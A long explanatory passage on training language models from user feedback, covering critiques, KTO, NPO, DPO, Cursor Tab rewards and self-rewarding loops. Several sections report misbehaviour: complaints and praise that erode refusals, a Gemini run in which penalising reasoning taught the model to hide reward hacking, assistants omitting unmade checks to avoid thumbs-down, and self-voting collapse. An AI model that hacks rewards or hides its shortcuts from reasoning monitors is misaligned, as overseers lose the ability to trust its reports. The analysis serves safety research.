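The same frozen model assigns the three labels, so SLIFT can still misread a critique. It also can't recover preferences the user never wrote down. For example, if the user didn't specify in the original request whether the email should be formal, the log may not show whether they changed their mind or wanted a formal email from the start.

### Harmful requests

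The training methods learn from a critique in the same way even when it asks for something the model shouldn't do. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the student wanted to hide the use of AI in homework. A single model shared by all three users took 11.6 sessions to learn this preference and 11.4 to learn the teacher's preference for friendly comments. The student objected only to features such as bold text and numbered lists, and an instruction to avoid those looks like any other style preference.

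Training on critiques can weaken refusals even when the model would still usually refuse after reading the critique. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, the model refuses, and the user writes "stop lecturing me and answer". To use invented numbers, the probability of the refusal's first word might be 0.95 originally and 0.60 after the model reads the complaint. The word's advantage is then log(0.60/0.95) = −0.46, so training makes the refusal less likely. After training on many such complaints, the model might start to comply without any pressure. Praise can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests, and training on that praise would reinforce those responses.

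Rewriting is less prone to this problem. If the model refuses again when it revises the response, the pair contains two refusals, and training on it does little to discourage refusing. The safety instruction in Jin and colleagues' prompt makes a second refusal more likely, and their filter can reject a harmful rewrite if the reward model gives it a low score. But this requires a reward model that scores refusals highly, and the one Peng and colleagues trained on user replies did so only after they corrected the complaints about justified refusals.

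*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that hindsight distillation can't by itself tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback, and that users could exploit this to steer a model gradually. The paper suggests adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets each complaint. In the refusal example, the principles would have to keep the hindsight probability at 0.95 or above, because any lower value would train the model to refuse less, even if it still refused most of the time.

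## Learning from rejections, thumbs-down and other negative feedback

A thumbs-down on the email to Maya shows that the user didn't want the draft, but not what the model should have written instead. Training can make the draft less probable, but a model's probabilities add up to 1, so other texts, which the user hasn't seen or approved, must become more probable.

### Where the probability goes

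Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out which alternatives gain. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the model wrote token y and the response received a reward of −1. One training step then changes the logit z of each token v in proportion to

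$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_y\,(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ +\,\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

where π_v is the token's current probability. The penalised token falls, and every other token rises in proportion to how probable it already was. The table applies one such step, with invented probabilities, to the word after "Hi Maya," when the user disliked the opening pleasantry.

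| Next word | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (hope you are well) | 0.60 | −0.240 | 0.50 |
| "Hope" (you are well) | 0.30 | +0.180 | 0.38 |
| "Thursday's" (meeting is at 3) | 0.08 | +0.048 | 0.09 |
| "Yo" | 0.02 | +0.012 | 0.02 |

Almost 90% of the probability that the rejected opening loses goes to another version of the same pleasantry. The model would need further thumbs-downs, on drafts that start with "Hope", before it opened most emails by mentioning the meeting. How well a negative label works depends on whether the model's next most likely output is good or has the same fault.

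A reward of +1 reverses all the signs, so the chosen word becomes more probable and every alternative becomes less probable, even those that are just as good. Unlike negative labels, which keep a model's responses varied, positive labels therefore make them more uniform.

The penalty for a bad response also needs a limit. With a reward of −1, the policy-gradient loss is log π(y | x), which falls without bound as the response's probability approaches zero. This matters less with on-policy data, because the model soon stops generating the response and is no longer penalised for it. But a logged response stays in the dataset, so each pass through the data would lower its probability further. Developers can limit this effect by penalising drift or by using a loss that flattens out once the response is improbable.

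Training may also change the sign of a reward, because developers often subtract a batch's average reward from each response's reward. Zhu and colleagues point out that, when the scores come from a reward model, the same response can then count as positive in a batch of weak responses and negative in a batch of strong ones.

### KTO: learning from unpaired labels

DPO needs two responses to the same request, but a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has only one rated response per request. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss function for such data. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. People typically feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

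KTO uses the log-ratio h from DPO, which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\bigl[1 - \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if the response was good} \\ \lambda_U\,\bigl[1 - \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if it was bad} \end{cases}$$

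Here the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the current model from the reference model, which measures how much the model has changed overall. The loss falls when the log-ratio of a desirable response rises above z₀ or that of an undesirable response falls below it. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count.

At the start of training, h and z₀ are both 0, so a rejected email with λ_U = 1 has a loss of 0.5. If h later falls to −10 and z₀ rises to 2, with β = 0.1, the loss is σ(−1.2), or about 0.23. The loss can't fall below 0, so as it gets closer to 0, training lowers the email's probability less and less.

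The push also fades in the other direction. It is strongest when h equals z₀ and only 18% as strong at a distance of 30 on either side. If training has made a response much more probable and one user then rejects it, the rejection has little effect under KTO. This protects the model from mistaken clicks, but it also makes errors that the model has learned thoroughly harder to correct. DPO instead gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

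Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they split DPO's own pairs into separate good and bad examples. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which is useful because feedback logs are lopsided. According to *SLIME (2026)*, KTO handles such imbalance by adjusting the weights on good and bad examples.

In the WildChat sample that Peng and colleagues classified, 17% of follow-up messages were negative and 1% were positive. To give both groups the same total weight, developers would have to count each positive message 17 times as much as each negative one. This would also magnify any faults in the positive feedback, such as praise for answering improper requests.

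### The negative half of DPO

DPO contains a penalty of its own. Its training step for one pair follows the direction

$$\beta\,w\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\bigr]$$

where ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights would have to change to raise a text's log-probability, and w is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong ranking. The second term is the negative half. It pushes the rejected text down with the same weight that the first term uses to push the preferred text up.

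Developers who have only the rejected text can drop the other half. If the preferred text's log-ratio is set to 0 in the DPO loss, what remains, multiplied by 2/β, is *negative preference optimization* (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y^-)}\bigr)$$

Researchers developed NPO to make models unlearn specific content. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why NPO is gentler than a plain penalty. NPO pushes down a text's probability with strength 2σ(βh), where h is the natural log of the ratio of the text's current probability to its starting probability. The strength is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.2 when h reaches −22. The text is then less than a billionth as probable as at the start, but in a 40-token email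 each token is still, on average, 58% as probable as before.

### When the preferred text becomes less probable too

In DPO, the push to make the rejected text less probable can outweigh the push to make the preferred text more probable. The loss falls whenever the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less probable. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability may shift to a text that is worse than either.

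Suppose a toy model answers a dangerous request with one word and represents the request only as a single number s, for how firmly to refuse. The logits are 1.5s for "Never", s for "No" and −s for "Yes". An annotator finds "Never" too harsh and prefers "No". Training on this preference with DPO lowers s, because that is the only way to raise "No" relative to "Never".

| Response | Label | s = 0.5 | s = −0.5 |
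|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | Rejected | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| "No" | Preferred | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| "Yes" | None | 0.14 | 0.60 |

Training worked by DPO's measure, because "No" is now more probable than "Never". But the annotator wanted a politer refusal, and the model agrees to the dangerous request 60% of the time. Real models represent a request with thousands of numbers and can usually separate tone from content, though this gets harder as the two responses become more alike.

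*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents the same failure in language models. Preference training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests shifted probability from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. The paper traces this to pairs of similar responses and proposes a score, CHES, that compares the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the failure.

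User feedback produces many such pairs, because small edits and rewrites that fix one complaint leave most of a draft unchanged. Besides filtering them out, developers can use the combined loss, whose SFT term increases when the preferred text becomes less probable.

An unpaired thumbs-down carries a similar risk. In the toy model, penalising "Never" on its own also lowers s and makes "Yes" more probable. A user who dislikes the tone of a refusal could weaken refusals in general, even if they don't want the model to comply.

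### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues found that training only on negative labels works surprisingly well for mathematics, even though such labels leave out so much. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt 7,500 problems, eight times each per round, and checked the final answers automatically. They trained one version of the model only on its correct solutions, another only on its wrong ones, and another on both using GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares responses to the same prompt.

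The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a standard set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
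| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong solutions alone nearly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the model's ability to find a correct answer within many attempts, which training on correct solutions reduced. The AIME gap at 256 attempts, 53.3% versus 46.7%, is smaller than it looks because it amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems.

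The formula for the logits explains the result. This model was already good at mathematics, so when training suppressed a wrong step, the probability moved to other plausible steps, many of them right. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested this condition directly. Training on failures alone led to clear gains when the model was already strong at the task, but for weak models it produced no noticeable improvement and training on successes worked better.

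Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on failures alone, but not when they included correct solutions at one-tenth weight. A small amount of positive feedback may be enough to keep training stable, which would be useful for training on feedback logs if the result holds there.

Xu and colleagues studied a case closer to user feedback, in which a program that fails a test is wrong but one that passes the few available tests may still contain a bug. Between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed were wrong. If training rewards every program that passes, the model learns to pass the tests by shortcuts.

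The NOPO method applies the NPO loss to failures and gives no direct reward for passing. It multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. If two of eight attempts pass, each of the six failures gets a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is 0, because the model has no sign of a better direction and would only exchange one failure for another.

Before training, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 46.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts on five benchmarks in coding, logic and mathematics. GRPO raised this to 48.9% and NOPO to 52.9%. Qwen3-8B started at 44.9% and reached 48.3% with GRPO and 52.1% with NOPO.

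All these results come from tasks with checkable answers, not from user reactions. A failed test is reliable evidence of an error, but a user may reject a correct answer out of haste, taste or confusion. NOPO also requires the share of attempts that passed, which is unavailable because a user normally sees only one response. The case for training on negative user feedback alone is still mostly theoretical.

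### Polarity from real conversations

Liu and colleagues tried KTO on real conversations. They used the language-model detector described earlier to find praise and complaints, and labeled the response before each one as good or bad, but made no other use of what the users wrote. They trained two small models on each collection of conversations and had GPT-4 score them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users.

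| Model and training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, no training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B, no training | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.08 | 11.7 |

Vicuna gained almost nothing on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench with both collections. Its largest drop was 4.7 points, on LMSYS data. This is somewhat more than the variation of 1.3 to 3.4 points between repeated runs of the other methods with the same model and data. Mistral started from much lower scores and improved, especially on WildChat data.

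The responses in WildChat came from ChatGPT, so Mistral may have gained mainly by imitating a stronger model's praised responses. Mistral's WildBench score rose to 51.7 when it was simply trained on new responses from GPT-4o-mini, another stronger model, to the WildChat requests that had drawn complaints. Vicuna had less to gain from imitation.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of complaints, because KTO trained on praise at the same time. Some of the praise in LMSYS was for jailbreaks, the detector made many mistakes, and neither model had written the responses it trained on. Polarity might be more useful with cleaner labels and on-policy data. OpenAI had such data when it used ChatGPT's thumbs ratings as a reward in 2025, but the result was not encouraging.

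### Cursor Tab: when to say nothing

A code editor can collect far more rejections. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues wanted fewer unwanted suggestions, because these interrupt a programmer's work.

They describe an older solution from GitHub Copilot. In 2022, an outside programmer found that Copilot used a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the resulting score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself to stay silent when programmers would probably reject a suggestion. With the simplified reward described earlier (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none),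 the expected reward is p − 0.25, where p is the chance of acceptance:

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | Suggest |
| 25% | 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0 | Either |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05 | Show nothing |

The same method works for any threshold. To make the model offer a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 40%, developers would set the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. Developers who choose 0.75 and −0.25 are judging that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, and feedback cannot determine whether that judgment is right.

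Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of making further suggestions elsewhere in the code. If size didn't count, completing a bracket would earn as much reward as writing a whole function, and the model could score well by suggesting only what is obvious.

Policy gradient training requires user reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

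If both figures are relative changes over the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303, so rejections would fall by 30%, from 700 to 487. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from interrupting programmers less often. GitHub's figures for its next edit suggestions show the same pattern.

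### Timeouts that count as rejections

Programmers rarely press a button to reject a suggestion, so software has to infer rejection from what they do. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction of Cursor's method. The editor plugin reports a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds, or if they make any other edit.

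This rule mislabels several kinds of behaviour. After 10 seconds, a programmer may still be reading the suggestion or may have left their desk. If a programmer agrees with a suggestion and types it out exactly, the plugin treats the typing as another edit and records a rejection. Longer suggestions probably time out more often because they take longer to read, so a model trained on these labels could learn to write short suggestions even when programmers want long ones.

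Such errors also shift the threshold. Suppose the plugin records a third of welcome suggestions as rejections. A suggestion that programmers want 36% of the time would have a recorded acceptance rate of 24%, and the model would learn to withhold it. The true threshold would be 37.5% instead of the intended 25%.

RLinf's published results can't show how much this matters in practice, because its developers didn't have enough real users and had a language model grade the suggestions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on these grades.

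Developers could treat a timeout as a missing label unless there is other evidence of rejection, such as the programmer pressing Escape or writing something different. This would leave fewer but more reliable labels. They could also compare the suggestion with the code a few minutes later to see whether the programmer typed the suggestion by hand.

### Blame for the wrong words

A thumbs-down is a single verdict on the whole response. If the email to Maya is perfect except that it gives the time as 2 instead of 3, a thumbs-down penalises all 40 tokens, because it contains no information about where the error is. A written critique can direct the penalty to particular tokens.

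The logit formula limits how much negative feedback harms basic language skills. A token with a probability of 0.99, such as the second half of a common phrase, has its logit lowered by only 0.01, compared with 0.24 for a token with a probability of 0.6. Most of the reduction falls on words for which the model had real alternatives. Some of these will be good choices, such as a friendly greeting in an email that gave the wrong time.

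Over many emails, the errors should partly cancel out, because friendly greetings will also appear in emails that users like, while wrong times will mostly appear in emails they reject. This only works if training includes the liked emails. With negative labels alone, training penalises the greeting whenever it appears in a rejected email and never rewards it, so a model could gradually lose harmless habits along with harmful ones.

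### Learned caution

Negative feedback also encourages a model to do less. If Cursor had penalised rejections but given no reward for acceptance, the expected reward of any suggestion would be −0.25(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user accepts it. This is negative unless acceptance is certain, so the best policy would be never to suggest anything.

A chat assistant has to respond, but it can still avoid risk by giving users less to reject. It might write vaguer answers, add more qualifications or ask a question instead of attempting the task. Cursor's coding agent Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work.

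A model that has learned to withhold suggestions is hard to correct because it gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. Suppose programmers would accept 40% of a model's suggestions for a new software library, but early rejections have lowered the model's estimate to 20%, which is below the threshold for showing a suggestion. The model then shows nothing and receives no further reactions, so its estimate stays too low. Policy gradient methods need some random variation in what the model does, and there is too little once the model is almost certain to withhold suggestions. Developers can show suggestions below the threshold on a small share of requests, though this interrupts programmers slightly more often.

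### Penalising what the model admits

A model can also avoid a penalty by hiding the behaviour that triggers it. As quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for signs of *reward hacking*, or shortcuts that raise the measured reward in ways the designers did not want.

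The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, but terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so the reasoning alone suggested that it was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

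Penalties from users could also teach a model to hide what it failed to do, because users react only to what they can see. If the assistant writes "I couldn't check whether Maya is free on Thursday", some users will press thumbs-down. The model could avoid the thumbs-down by checking the calendar or by leaving out the sentence, and the label rewards both equally. Before treating a drop in complaints as an improvement, developers would need to compare the response with the log of what the assistant did, such as whether it opened the calendar.

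## Using the model's own critique as the label

A model can critique all of its responses, including those that users never react to. Training on these critiques requires only prompts, whereas hindsight distillation also requires the user's next message. However, the same weights produce both the draft and the critique, so the critique can miss the draft's faults. If the model has learned that any good email opens with a pleasantry, it will include one in the email to Maya, and its critique will not flag it.

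### Critique, revise, train

Anthropic popularised the approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, named after a "constitution" of written principles. The first stage worked like this:

1. The model responded to a prompt, often one designed to elicit something harmful.
2. It criticised its response according to one of the principles.
3. It rewrote the response to address the critique, sometimes repeating both steps with other principles.
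4. Developers used SFT to train a model on the final revisions.

In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses using the principles. Its choices helped to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Given the principle "include only what the recipient needs", the model might criticise the pleasantry in Maya's email and delete it. The shorter email then becomes the target text, and the training data leaves out the critique. These steps don't guarantee that the revision is better than the draft.

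Newer methods therefore also train the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for it. The first scores the critique alone on six criteria, such as whether it is specific and faithful to the draft, so a well-written critique can score highly even if the revision is no better. The second compares only the draft and the revision, giving 1, 0.5 or 0, so it could reward a useless critique if the model improved the draft anyway. The third scores the draft, critique and revision together, based on whether the critique found a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it.

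### Scoring several drafts

A model can also produce preference pairs by ranking its own responses. Yuan and colleagues introduced *self-rewarding language models* in 2024. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO to prefer a high-scoring response over a low-scoring one. If it scores four drafts of an email to Maya 5, 4, 3 and 2, it trains to prefer the draft that scored 5 over the one that scored 2. The updated model then writes and scores the responses for the next round, so training changes how it scores responses as well as how it writes them.

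### Grading against written criteria

A *rubric* replaces the overall score with a list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here s is the response's score on criterion c_k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the correct time has weight 5, brevity 2 and an informal tone 1. A wordy, informal email with the right time scores 6, and a short, informal one with the wrong time scores 3. Edit distance penalized wordiness more than the wrong time.

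Moonshot AI used rubrics to train its Kimi K2 model on tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), developers first taught the model to judge by including preference data in its SFT stage. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several responses to each prompt and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. It used three sets of criteria:

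- core values, such as clarity and an objective tone
- rules against reward hacking, such as a ban on opening with praise for the user's question
- criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction

Some criteria were mandatory, but K2 could weigh the others against its own preferences, which limits how much outside information they supply.

Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, uses *generative reward models*, which write out an evaluation instead of only producing a number. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using them for chat, coding and search agents, in addition to rewards from verified results. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model can't specialise in satisfying one. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, reports that DeepSeek-V4 also acts as its own generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify.

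### Rewarding agreement

If answers are short enough to compare, agreement between them can replace a written critique. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward for matching the others. In *majority voting*, the reward is 1 if an answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. In a softer version, the reward is the share of samples with the same answer, so an answer that appears in 3 out of 10 samples gets 0.3.

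This works better for mathematics than for email, because ten good emails to Maya will probably all be worded differently. A program could still extract the meeting time from each email and compare the times.

### Why self-judgment can work

Judging an answer can be easier than producing it, just as checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving it. A model that tends to open emails with a pleasantry may still recognise, when asked, that the sentence adds nothing. Training on that judgment teaches the model to leave the pleasantry out by default. The advantage is smaller when judging requires the same knowledge as writing, and models tend to be poor judges of problems they can't fix.

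New information about the world or the user still has to come from outside the model, through written principles, human preference data or tasks with checkable answers. K2's training used all three, and results on the checkable tasks also updated its critic. Moonshot's idea is that better judgment on these tasks carries over to subjective ones. That is plausible for factual accuracy, but results on math problems won't teach a critic whether a particular user likes pleasantries.

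### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the self-rewarding loop. The reward is the log-probability the current model gives a response, r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x), rather than a written judgment. In each round, the model writes n pairs of responses, and training widens the difference in probability between the two responses in each pair. The model becomes more confident in what it already preferred, an effect called *sharpening*.

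Let y* be the model's most probable response to a prompt, and let κ₀ be the average of 1/π₀(y* | x) over prompts before training. If the most probable response always has a probability of 0.02, κ₀ is 50. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can't reliably make a model confident if κ₀ is large compared with n. After T rounds, their bound is

$$P\bigl[\pi_T(y^*_T \mid x) \le 1 - \delta\bigr] \;\lesssim\; \frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

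where I_T is the influence of the starting model, S is what remains once that influence has faded, and the symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives its top response a probability of 1 − δ or less.

The bound has four conditions:

- The model class must contain the ideal policy for the training objective.
- The top response must always have a probability of at least c, for every prompt and in every round.
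- It must lead the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least γ.
- The weight β on the drift penalty must be no larger than about 1/√n.

The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much data per round roughly halves it. The influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 50, S is 10, and I_T falls from 7.1 after one round to 2.1 after two and 0.6 after three.

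In Fu and colleagues' formula, extra rounds can at most halve the bound, which doesn't fully support their conclusion that repetition overcomes a poor start. This limit follows because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and I_T is never larger than S.

The theorem also does not cover whether the top response is correct. "Failure" here means that the model lacks confidence in that response. A model that gave Maya the wrong time with probability 0.99 would count as a success. Sharpening improves accuracy only where the model's top response is already correct.

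### How a majority makes an error grow

Suppose Maya works in another time zone and the assistant has to convert the meeting time. The correct answer is 5. Out of ten sampled answers, six are 4, three are 5 and one is 3. Majority voting gives each 4 a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The average reward is 0.6, so each 4 has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and the other answers, including the correct 5s, have an advantage of −0.6.

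A policy-gradient step changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's share of the samples times its advantage. This product is 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24 for "4", −0.18 for "5" and −0.06 for "3". The table shows this step repeated three times, assuming that the samples always match the model's probabilities and that each logit changes by exactly this product.

| Answer | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
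|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (wrong) | 60% | 69% | 76% | 81% |
| 5 (correct) | 30% | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| 3 (wrong) | 10% | 9% | 7% | 6% |

The average self-assigned reward equals the majority's share of the samples, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.81 while accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.13. A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well. If six samples had been correct instead, the same training would have strengthened the right answer.

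### Measuring the loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, developed measures for this problem. They compare the reward r_i that each of G samples receives with the reward r*_i that it would get from an answer key. The *reward noise rate* is the average gap:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

In the time-zone example, the six wrong answers get a reward of 1 instead of 0, and the three correct ones get 0 instead of 1. Nine of the ten rewards are wrong, so the noise rate is 0.9. The softer reward gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three distinct answers, which lowers the noise rate to 0.58, but the wrong answer still gets the highest reward.

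The *self-feedback bias rate* measures how closely the rewards follow the model's own opinion:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$$

Here r̃_i is the reward the model would assign using only its own samples. When the reward is a single model's vote, it equals r̃_i and the rate is 1. This is harmful only when the majority is wrong.

To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and added controlled errors to the true rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own opinion amplified both correct and incorrect updates. With real self-rewards, the noise built up during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers, especially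 those the model was confident in.

### Adding a second model

Their remedy is to pool the votes of two models. Suppose a second model answers the time-zone question with seven 5s, two 4s and one 3. Of the 20 pooled answers, ten are 5 and eight are 4, so the correct answer, 5, wins. The self-feedback bias rate for the first model's ten samples falls from 1 to 0.1, because the pooled vote labels nine of them differently from that model's own vote.

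The full method, RLER, also mixes the hard and soft rewards, relying more on the majority vote when the models are confident in it and training on fewer samples of the majority answer when they are not. At the end, it merges the two models' weights. Tan and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem in total. The scores are percentages.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
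|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model's own judgments | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of matching samples | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding (best earlier method) | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Two models (RLER) | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The two-model method came within 1.4 points of training on true answers. Training on the model's own judgments cut average accuracy by almost half, and was the only method to lower it. That second result is the closest to a test of self-critiques as labels, and it is discouraging, although a model of this size and type may be an unusually poor judge.

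All the methods without an answer key also reduced the share of problems that the model could solve within eight attempts. That fits sharpening, since a model that concentrates on its most frequent answer produces fewer of the others, which were sometimes right. Pooling doesn't remove errors that both models share. When the pooled majority was wrong, RLER's selection of samples lowered the noise rate from 65.5% to 50.5%, which is still high.

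### Why more problems can cause collapse

Voting on one problem can only entrench that problem's answer, but voting on many can lead a model to give the same answer to all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites experiments in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

Ding explains this with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−". Each problem has its own parameter, and all the problems share another that pushes every answer in the same direction, like a general habit of answering "yes". With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from every problem. If random variation in the samples tips the shared parameter towards "+", more votes come out as "+", and those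 votes push the parameter further in that direction.

The process is a race. Once the model is confident about a problem, the shared push has little effect on it. Adding problems slows the growth of confidence in each one but not the growth of the shared habit. The habit wins above a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

Here λ is the strength of the shared parameter, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, and a is the initial confidence. F(a) is how fast a problem moves towards its own majority answer at that confidence, and F* is the highest speed it reaches. In simulations, raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 problems to 60.

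In runs that collapsed, the self-assessed reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The model's majority answer was right on 80% of problems at the start, but by the end the model gave the same answer to every problem. With three samples per problem, no run collapsed if the model's initial probability for its preferred answers was above about 79%.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. Networks built without the shared direction never collapsed, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But initial confidence protected networks less than the theory predicted, since 17 of 42 runs collapsed in a setting where almost no problems started in the uncertain range. Rewarding a balanced overall mix of answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but it settled on another pattern unrelated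 to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

Ding didn't test pretrained language models, so the critical numbers don't apply to them directly. The mechanism could still matter for deployed assistants, whose logs contain far more than 512 requests. For example, an email assistant might use the same standard opening across emails, and self-critiques could reinforce that habit in all of them at once.

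### Does a model prefer its own writing?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own text above equally good text from others. It is hard to measure because a model that gets a question wrong will probably also misjudge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by using models of matched ability as a baseline. This reduced the apparent self-preference on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by an average of 98.76%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, self-preference remained statistically significant for 7 of the 11 models.

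*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using a task with no correct answers. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after further controls. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Developers can easily remove this cue by hiding who wrote each text.

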